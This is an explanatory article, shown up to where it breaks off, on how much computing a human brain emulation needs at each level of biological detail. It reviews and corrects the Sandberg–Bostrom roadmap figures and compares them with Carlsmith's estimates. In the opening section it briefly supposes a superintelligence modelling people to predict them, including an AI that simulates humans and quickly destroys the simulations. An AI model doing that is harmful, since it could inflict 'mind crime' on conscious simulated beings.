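# The computing cost of emulating a human brain at different levels of biological detail

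## What is a brain emulation, and what are its levels of detail?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal steps as the brain. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of a human brain. The idea is relevant to advanced AI because a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would often have reason to predict what particular people will do, such as whether an official will sign an order or how a negotiator will answer an offer. It could do this by modeling a person's brain and running the model forward, but it would have to choose how much detail to include. A brain can be described as a few hundred connected regions, as billions of cells or as an astronomical number of molecules, and more detailed models take far more computing to run. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008),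 a technical report from Oxford University, is still the usual starting point for thinking about these choices.

The choice also matters morally, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm done to conscious beings inside a computation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations.

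### Neurons, synapses and the unit of computing

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its outer membrane has a voltage across it, which changes as proteins in the membrane called ion channels open and close to let charged atoms through. Branching fibres called dendrites collect input from other cells. When the combined input pushes the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels along an output fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and neuroscientists think the longer-lasting changes underlie learning and memory. Neuromodulators such as dopamine are chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other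 inputs, often across many cells at once and for longer than a spike lasts.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). Most neurons are quiet most of the time, and recordings from human cortex and hippocampus often show average rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second.

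The widely cited count of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, which supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the average (95% confidence interval). A later study used the same method on five elderly women's brains and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of computing because the whole range spans less than a factor of two. The tenfold uncertainty about synapses matters more because updating them often takes up most of the computation in a brain model.

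The standard measure of that work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in one second what would take a person doing one sum per second about 32 million years. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain span fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending mostly on the level of detail.

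### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level functions on another, as when a laptop plays a game written for a 1980s console. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that matches both a system's outward results and the internal causal dynamics that produce them, whereas a simulation need only match the results.

They give a formal version too. Suppose a brain has state x(t) at time t and receives input I. A rule f carries it to its next state, and a function g turns states into outputs:

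x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X, a rule F and an output function G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and almost the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs of an emulation then match because its steps match the brain's, not because G was chosen to make them match.

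Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model's behaviour diverges from the original's, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. In practice, nobody could then distinguish the model's behaviour from something the original brain might have done.

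Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

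Whether a model counts as an emulation also depends on the level of detail. A program that reproduces how spikes cause other spikes, but does not model ion channels, could emulate a brain at the level of spiking cells but would only be a simulation at the level of ion channels.

### The eleven levels

The roadmap's scale of detail adapts one that John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It runs from level 1, the coarsest, to level 11, the finest.

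| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, joined by the wiring typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity as an average over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, the firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
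| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit, and the internal geometry of the cell |
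| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Most of the practical argument concerns levels 4 and 5, in the middle of the table. The typical level 4 model is the point neuron, which has no spatial shape and spikes when the sum of its inputs crosses a threshold. The typical level 5 model is the compartment model, which divides a neuron into small connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels. The difference matters because a real dendrite can produce a local spike before any signal reaches the cell body, and a point neuron has no dendrites where this could happen.

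Models further down the table require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. Basic mechanics is well understood, so a molecular model needs little theory, but it needs enormous computing power and huge quantities of simple data (which molecule is where). A level 1 model takes little computing power to run, but its builders must already know what the parts of a mind compute. A superintelligence that understood the brain far better than neuroscientists do could perhaps build models at coarse levels where they cannot.

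The workshop's participants held an informal poll on which level is enough, and the consensus was somewhere from level 4 to level 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4, and that a full account of the brain's computation probably takes level 6 or finer. A poll of invited experts is weak evidence, but there has been little firmer evidence since. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary biological detail as a central unresolved question that only experiments can settle.

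Ranking models on a single scale of detail is also a simplification. Zanichelli and colleagues grade them on seven separate dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the capacity of synapses to change and the treatment of neuromodulators. A model can have detailed neurons but invented wiring. An emulation could also model some parts of the brain in finer detail than others.

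### Scale separation

An emulation at any level coarser than the atomic one leaves out detail, which works only under a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. When processes in a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, the large-scale ones can become insensitive to the details of the small-scale ones. A model can then simulate only the large-scale processes.

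A computer is the clearest example of a system that can be reproduced without modeling all its physical details. Each bit depends on fluctuating electric currents in a circuit, but the fluctuations almost never turn a 0 into a 1, so a model of what the computer does can track the bits and ignore the electrons. Similarly, an accurate model of a laser can follow the growth and decay of the light's main patterns without following the individual atoms.

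Turbulence is the standard case where this fails. There is no gap in size between large and small eddies, and disturbances pass between them, so Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that large-scale prediction is impossible without simulating the entire small scale. That is slightly too strong, because engineers routinely estimate the average drag on a wing in turbulent air without following every eddy, though they can't predict the exact course of the flow this way.

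Where the brain falls between these cases is an open question. A separation might exist at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it possible but less likely that only the activity of minicolumns (small columns of cortical neurons) matters, not that of single cells. They cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. That result is a problem for levels 1 to 3, which average over many neurons, but it doesn't show whether a model must include anything finer than a spike. If no separation existed at any workable scale, emulation would be infeasible, because details too fine for the model to include would keep affecting the behavior it is meant to reproduce.

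### What counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also list criteria for a successful emulation, three of which matter most here. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning without replicating a particular person. An individual emulation produces activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. A mind emulation has the same kind of subjective experiences that the original brain would have had.

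The roadmap leaves the last of these largely unexamined, on the ground that consciousness is too poorly understood. It is not obvious that meeting the individual criterion would guarantee it. Bostrom's earlier paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* assumes that simulated people would be conscious if the simulation were "sufficiently fine-grained" and a widely accepted view in the philosophy of mind were correct. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) frames the question of how fine is sufficient in terms of a "critical level" for consciousness, the coarsest description that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. A simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, because wetness depends on actual water. A simulated brain would lack consciousness for the same reason only if consciousness depends on something beneath the steps that the program reproduces.

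*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a machine is conscious only if its own physical dynamics share a brain's organisation in the respects that matter for consciousness. The machine need not copy the biology, but describing it as running the right computation is not enough. If so, two computers running the same brain model at the same level of detail could differ in whether they are conscious and can be harmed.

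Predicting what a person will do is a less demanding goal than emulating their brain. It may only require predicting one decision in one situation, without reproducing a lifetime of behaviour or irrelevant memories. A probability is often enough when certainty is impossible, much as average drag is enough for the engineer. The prediction also doesn't have to follow the same steps as the brain. For questions close to what the person has already written, even the diary model might be adequate.

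Answering harder questions requires a more detailed model. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares modelling a person to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the aeroplane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineering model must also include the flow of air over the wings, and each gain in accuracy makes the computation more like an aeroplane flying. A model of a person that has to cope with unfamiliar situations might likewise become more like the person as it gets more accurate. But Arbital points out that an efficient predictor could instead use a probability distribution over the ways a person might be, without ever simulating one exact human.

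A model would not be morally safe just because it falls short of emulation. Arbital holds that creating a sapient being almost certainly does not require simulating a brain down to the neural level. No experiment supports that judgement, but Arbital is right that mind crime requires only that the model be a person, not that it be the same person whose behaviour it predicts.

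## How much computing does each level need, according to the 2008 roadmap?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the processing power each level needs by multiplying the number of things the model must update, the number of operations per update, and the number of updates per second of simulated time.

FLOP/s = entities × FLOP per entity per step × steps per second

This is the FLOP/s needed to run the model as fast as a living brain. A model running at a tenth of that speed needs a tenth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory. The memory needed is the number of entities times the bytes each one takes up.

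| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 "per ms" | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
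| 7 Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

The roadmap has question marks in place of processing figures for levels 1, 2 and 11, though it estimates that the wiring between 100,000 brain regions at level 2 would fit in about 30 megabytes of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from the roadmap, which covers levels 3 to 9. Level 10 needs thirteen orders of magnitude more than the top of that range, mostly because molecules move so fast that the model needs far shorter time steps.

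Sandberg and Bostrom call these counts "quite debatable". They could tolerate large errors because they were forecasting when emulation would become affordable, and a tenfold error shifts their forecast by only about five years. The same error matters more for a superintelligence with a fixed amount of computing, because it changes the number of people the system can model tenfold.

### Working through levels 4, 5 and 6

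The level 4 estimate is based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, or 10^15 connections. This connection count is at the top of the usual range for the human brain, and using the bottom of the range would reduce the computing needed tenfold.

The model takes one step per millisecond, roughly the length of a spike. This is a little coarse by the roadmap's own standard, since Sandberg and Bostrom argue elsewhere that an emulation should resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. The order in which two neurons fire can decide whether the synapse between them strengthens or weakens. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 modifiable synapses at several levels of timing precision, and found that the same synapse could end up stronger in one run and weaker in another. Such errors are serious in a model of a particular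 person, whose memories depend on those strengths.

The printed figure for level 4, 10^18 FLOP/s, also doesn't match the other numbers in its row. Ten operations for each of 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second, come to 10^19 FLOP/s. The printed figure requires one operation per connection per step. Sandberg and Bostrom may have meant ten operations for each neuron and one for each connection, in which case the neurons add only 10^15 FLOP/s, a negligible amount. But they also give each connection four state variables (quantities that change as the model runs), and a computer can't update four variables with one operation, so 10^19 fits their description better.

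At level 5 the entity is the compartment, a piece of a neuron that must be small enough for its voltage to be nearly uniform. Modellers usually make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along the fibre, so the voltages of neighbouring compartments differ by only about 5%. This would allow lengths of 100 to 200 micrometres, but heavily branched cells need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, again giving 10^4 per neuron and 10^15 in all. They set the time step at 0.1 milliseconds because ion channels open in about that time.

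The cost per compartment comes from Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, who counted the operations in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic 1952 account of how ion channels produce a spike. He arrived at 120 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, or 1,200 per millisecond, and the roadmap rounds this to 10^3 "per ms per compartment". Read literally, that gives

10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP per ms × 10^3 ms per second = 10^21 FLOP/s.

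The printed 10^22 comes from multiplying by the 10^4 steps in a second instead, as if each step took 1,000 operations. Izhikevich's count supports the lower figure, though that figure may be slightly too low for a real neuron, because the Hodgkin-Huxley model has only four variables and level 5 allows ten per compartment. An appendix to the roadmap gives another figure for the same 10^15 compartments, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which mistakes the number of operations needed per millisecond for the number needed per second.

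These errors affect the choice between levels. In the printed figures, level 5 needs ten thousand times as much computing as level 4, but correcting both rows reduces the ratio to a hundred.

Level 6 adds chemistry, which the roadmap represents with 10^2 substances per compartment, presumably because researchers have identified about 200 that take part in changing the strength of synapses. The time step and the number of operations per update stay the same, so updating 10^18 concentrations takes 10^25 FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed figure for level 5. The added substances account for a factor of 100, and the other factor of 10 comes from the number of compartments, which rises from 10^15 to 10^16 with no stated reason. The roadmap may have used 10^16 by mistake, since that is also the total number of state variables at level 5.

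The level 6 estimate is also generous because it allows about 1,000 operations for every concentration, the same number that level 5 allows for a whole compartment with ten variables. At level 5's rate of 100 operations per variable, level 6 would need about 10^23 FLOP/s for 10^15 compartments. The requirement could be lower still because chemical processes in neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks, and a reaction that unfolds over an hour does not need 10,000 updates a second. Much of the chemistry at a synapse may also be redundant, with many reactions carrying out a few core functions in parallel.

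Some signalling chemicals drift through the fluid between cells, and a model that tracked them would need a grid covering the whole brain. At a spacing of 10 micrometres, a 1.4-litre brain would need 1.4 × 10^12 grid cells, which would add little to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom make another arithmetical slip here and give the number as 1.4 × 10^18, which would far exceed the number of compartments.

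### Memory

Memory at first rises much more slowly than processing, growing by only a quarter between levels 4 and 5, from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes. A level 4 model stores eight bytes per connection, four for the address of the neuron at the other end and four for the state of the synapse. A level 5 model stores ten one-byte variables per compartment, and it has as many compartments as connections. The extra computing demand of level 5 therefore comes almost entirely from updating roughly the same amount of data more often and with more complex equations.

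Both figures are probably too low. Four bytes can distinguish about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for 10^11 neurons unless the program numbers them locally. The level 5 figure leaves no room for addresses, and one byte allows only 256 values for a voltage. Over a range of 100 millivolts, those values are about 0.4 millivolts apart, so the small changes within a 0.1-millisecond step would often round to nothing. In NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks, a synapse typically takes up a few tens of bytes, according to *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need tens of thousands of terabytes.

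### The cost of a single neuron

Izhikevich's paper was a guide to choosing a neuron model, and his operation counts became the standard reference for how much computing each model needs. He assumed that a computer solves every model by the forward Euler method, which calculates how fast each variable is changing and assumes that rate holds until the next time step. He then chose a time step that gave reasonable accuracy and counted the operations, allowing ten for each exponential.

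| Model | Operations per step | Step (ms) | FLOP per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Hindmarsh-Rose | 30 | 0.25 | 120 |
| Wilson | 45 | 0.25 | 180 |
| Morris-Lecar | 60 | 0.1 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 1,200 |

The integrate-and-fire model is the simplest point neuron. Its voltage drifts back towards a resting value between inputs and resets after each spike. It is cheap, but it can't reproduce most of the firing patterns that real neurons show, such as bursts of spikes or a delay before the first one. Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable:

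dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I, du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage, I is the input and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage down. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the model resets it to c and adds d to u. Izhikevich could reproduce all twenty firing patterns on his list by adjusting the numbers a, b, c and d. By his count, the model needs about a ninetieth as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which can produce the same patterns but also represents the ion channels behind them.

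Later researchers have disputed that ratio. About a factor of ten of it comes from the longer time step, and a one-millisecond step is too long for Izhikevich's equations. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found that when each model uses steps short enough to give accurate results, Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley need about the same amount of computing, and integrate-and-fire still needs the least.

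In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) timed the models on a real computer. They ran each model with three solution methods and five step lengths, and compared the results with a very accurate reference run. With a one-millisecond step and the forward Euler method, Izhikevich's model produced nine spikes in a tenth of a second, compared with eleven in the reference run. One cause is the reset, which introduces a small timing error at every spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has no reset, because its equations produce the whole spike smoothly. At the settings that best balanced speed and accuracy for each model, a tenth of a second of activity took 0.022 seconds to compute with Izhikevich's model and 0.031 seconds with Hodgkin-Huxley, a difference of about 40% rather than ninetyfold.

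In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), the same three researchers ranked Hodgkin-Huxley as the most accurate model and the one needing the least computation, and Izhikevich's as the one needing the most. The raw times from 2017 seem a better guide than this ranking. In the 2017 paper, at least, the score for computation compares each model with a slow run of the same model, so a model can score well without being fast. These studies also tested only regular spiking, the simplest of the twenty patterns, and they measured how accurately a computer solved each model's equations, not how well the equations describe a neuron. Izhikevich's model with long time steps might still fit a real cell quite well if someone tuned its parameters at that step length.

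### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

The roadmap's figure for level 4 assumes that the computer updates every synapse a thousand times a second. Most synapses are idle nearly all that time. If a synapse needs attention only when a spike reaches it, the work depends on how often neurons fire. Brette and colleagues give the minimum for N neurons with p synapses each and an average firing rate of F as N × p × F spike deliveries per second. With the roadmap's numbers and one spike per second,

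10^11 × 10^4 × 1 = 10^15 deliveries per second,

compared with 10^18 updates when the clock drives everything. The saving is 1/(F × dt), where dt is the time step, so it shrinks as neurons fire faster. At the average rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second common in human recordings, it would be between 2,000-fold and 250-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce Brette and colleagues' cost formulas in their chapter on neural simulation, but their table does not use them.

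A program can ignore a synapse between spikes, even though the effect of each spike fades gradually. In many models the effect g of each synapse decays by the same rule, τ dg/dt = −g, where τ sets how long the decay takes, so the sum of these effects obeys that rule too. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, the program can therefore keep one running total, let it decay, and add a synapse's strength whenever a spike arrives there. Some rules for learning from spike timing allow the same shortcut. NEST takes a similar approach, updating neurons at regular time steps but processing a synapse only to deliver a spike.

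The neurons still need regular updates, which make up a significant share of the total once the synapses need little computing. On Izhikevich's counts, 10^11 integrate-and-fire neurons need 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the same number of neurons simulated with his own model need 1.3 × 10^15. Either way, the total for level 4 is roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, allowing one operation per delivery. That is close to the 10^15 that Joe Carlsmith reached in a 2020 survey of such estimates and that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts for a human brain. Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons alone would need 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and most of the thousandfold reduction in computing would disappear.

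The shortcut also fails for some biological mechanisms. NMDA receptors, which are important in learning, respond to a chemical signal in a way that depends on the receiving cell's voltage, so their effects do not simply add up. The effects of saturating synapses do not simply add up either, because a second spike soon after the first has less effect. Gap junctions, which join two neurons directly and let current flow between them, act continuously, so there is no event to trigger an update. If any of these mechanisms matter throughout the brain, the program must update part of the network at every step.

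A program could also save computing on neurons by updating each one only when it receives a spike. This requires a formula for the neuron's state at any later time, which the integrate-and-fire model has but the Hodgkin-Huxley model lacks. Random noise within the neuron makes its next spike time hard to calculate, and keeping a sorted queue of coming events takes extra computing. The savings would be small in a densely connected brain. A neuron with 10,000 synapses whose partners fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so it rarely has a quiet interval to skip. *EvtSNN* introduces a simulator of this kind and reports that it was the fastest program tested for networks of a few hundred neurons without learning, but that a clock-driven program was faster for larger networks.

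The reduction is smaller at level 5. A program can lengthen the time step while a detailed neuron is quiet and shorten it during a spike. *NeuroML-DB*, a paper on a public database of neuron models, found that the number of steps is then a fixed baseline plus a roughly constant number per spike. Quiet cells need less computing, but they still need the baseline steps. The thousandfold reduction therefore applies mainly to level 4, which widens the gap between the levels again. At ten operations per delivery, level 4's requirement falls from 10^19 FLOP/s to about 10^16, a hundred-thousandth of the corrected figure for level 5.

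A thousandfold cut in arithmetic does not make a simulation a thousand times faster. Pronold and colleagues report that simulations of networks of simple neurons spend most of their running time delivering spikes, and that the delay comes mainly from fetching data. For each spike, the processor has to look in thousands of scattered places in memory, and it often has to wait for the data. When they reorganised this part of NEST, they halved the number of instructions in it and reduced the running time by up to 40%. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulations of mammalian brains. A count of FLOP/s can therefore make a level 4 model of a brain look easier to run than it is.

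Sandberg and Bostrom leave the body and its surroundings out of their table because these would need only a tiny fraction of the computing. They estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s for a detailed body and several times that for an environment that convinces all the senses. This is negligible compared with a brain model that needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but sizeable compared with one that needs only 2 × 10^15. A model built only to predict one decision could use a much rougher simulated environment, or a written description of the situation if its builders had a way to feed that in.

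### The workshop poll

The table shows how much computing each level needs but not which level is detailed enough. For that, the roadmap relies mainly on the informal poll at the 2007 workshop. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, which span a factor of ten million in the roadmap's printed figures, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be needed, but they were closer to the consensus than this suggests, because they expected a mature emulation to run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

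Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants. Several worked on neurons or brain scanning, but the group also included an economist, two nanotechnology researchers and at least three philosophers. The roadmap gives no vote count and few of the reasons behind the votes. Fiala favored level 6, arguing that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, adapting proteins and the randomness of synapses all contribute to the brain's computation. That is good evidence that these things have effects, but a simpler rule might capture the same effects without representing each one.

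Some of the evidence the roadmap cites supports using simpler models. Herz and colleagues concluded in a 2006 review that neuron models with only a few compartments can carry out most of the computations known to matter for specific tasks, except possibly some processing in dendrites. Using ten Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron instead of 10,000 would reduce the computing needed for level 5 from 10^21 to about 10^18 FLOP/s.

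Sandberg and Bostrom also describe an experiment that could settle the question better than a vote. Researchers would simulate a small piece of brain in as much detail as they could, then remove detail step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed. In 2008 this was only a proposal, and the participants had voted without any such result for a whole brain.

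## Why do other estimates differ from the roadmap's?

Published estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to a survey by the research group AI Impacts (2015). Much of this spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to reproduce a brain's internal workings, while most other authors estimated what it would take to match a brain's abilities by any method.

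*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the computing power needed to match those abilities. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to forecast when AI would be able to do what people do. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a typical human brain can, given the right software. He judged success only by inputs and outputs, so the system doesn't need to be conscious, have moral status or be continuous with a particular person.

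A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters illustrates the difference between these aims. It produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synapse strengths could produce much the same rhythm. An engineer who only wants that rhythm can use any version that produces it. Someone who wants to predict how one crab's circuit will respond to unfamiliar conditions may need the version that matches that crab. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also keep the transitions between different rhythms smooth, and that most models don't reproduce this.

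### Adding up the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model how brain cells signal to each other. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He separately estimates the computing needed for synaptic transmission, for determining when neurons fire, and for learning.

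The budget for synaptic transmission counts only the spikes that arrive:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

His firing rates are lower than the 0.5 to 4 spikes per second common in human recordings. One reason is that recording methods tend to pick out active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. The other reason is that the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he estimated the true average at 0.16. If Lennie is wrong and neurons average 10 spikes per second, the top of the range rises tenfold.

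The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount. That takes one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers would be precise enough. In real synapses, the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this rise and fade in a 2010 estimate, and the high figure of 100 covers that with some room for other complications.

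The budget for firing depends on the neuron model and, as in the event-driven version of level 4, covers every time step.

| Neuron model | FLOP per ms | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in AI networks | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to copy a detailed neuron model | 10^7 | 10^21 |
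| The detailed neuron model itself (very rough) | 10^10 | 10^24 |

Carlsmith allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for neuron firing, and he thinks Hodgkin-Huxley neurons already include more detail than the brain's abilities require. He treats the figure of 10^15 for Izhikevich neurons as a decent default, but took the operation counts from Izhikevich without checking them. Skocik and Long's higher count for accurate runs would raise that default towards 10^17.

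The deep network in the table is the best evidence he found for a much higher estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues trained it in 2020 to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers when the model included voltage-dependent NMDA receptors, but only a single hidden layer when it didn't. Running the seven-layer network for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

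He doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does as well. He also points out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do difficult computations itself. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. This objection is good if the aim is to match the brain's abilities, but it is much weaker if the aim is to predict one particular brain, because then the computation needed to predict its neurons is what matters.

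Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave one argument for lower estimates. Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron cannot have more places where signals combine than it has inputs. If each addition takes one FLOP and each threshold takes ten, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP per update. If ten dendritic branches each apply a threshold before passing a signal on, the neuron needs 1,120. Even a threshold at every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

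However, this comparison assumes that the model updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synapse budget counts only spikes, so it starts from a much smaller number. He notes that the total could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000 if a model had to recompute that many branches per neuron every millisecond. Amodei's argument therefore gives little reason to expect that dendrites would add only a small amount of computing to a model that skips idle synapses.

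The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows what rules the brain uses. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse, which again gives at most 10^17 FLOP/s. A simple rule that strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides fire together takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, roughly doubles the computing a network needs without learning. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30.

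Some of the changes involved in learning are also rare. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive many of a neuron's inputs, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even a large calculation for each such change would add little to the total. But slow changes can depend on fast-changing variables, which a model might have to update constantly. With one-millisecond steps, each FLOP per synapse per step would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. He names learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

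With all three budgets at their maximum, the total is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 10^17. He adds nothing for neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and other kinds of signalling. He accepts that several affect behaviour, but most are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes. For example, a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of neuropeptides (signalling molecules). Such a mechanism could strongly influence a person's decisions and still need little computing.

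The resulting range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s includes the roughly 2 × 10^15 that level 4 of the roadmap needs with event-driven synapses. Carlsmith set out to match the brain's abilities, but this part of his work describes something close to a spiking emulation. His total is lower than the roadmap's printed 10^18 largely because his synapse budget is also event-driven.

### Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex

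The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina in 1988. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as well as a retina does would take 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina does considerably more than this, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting.

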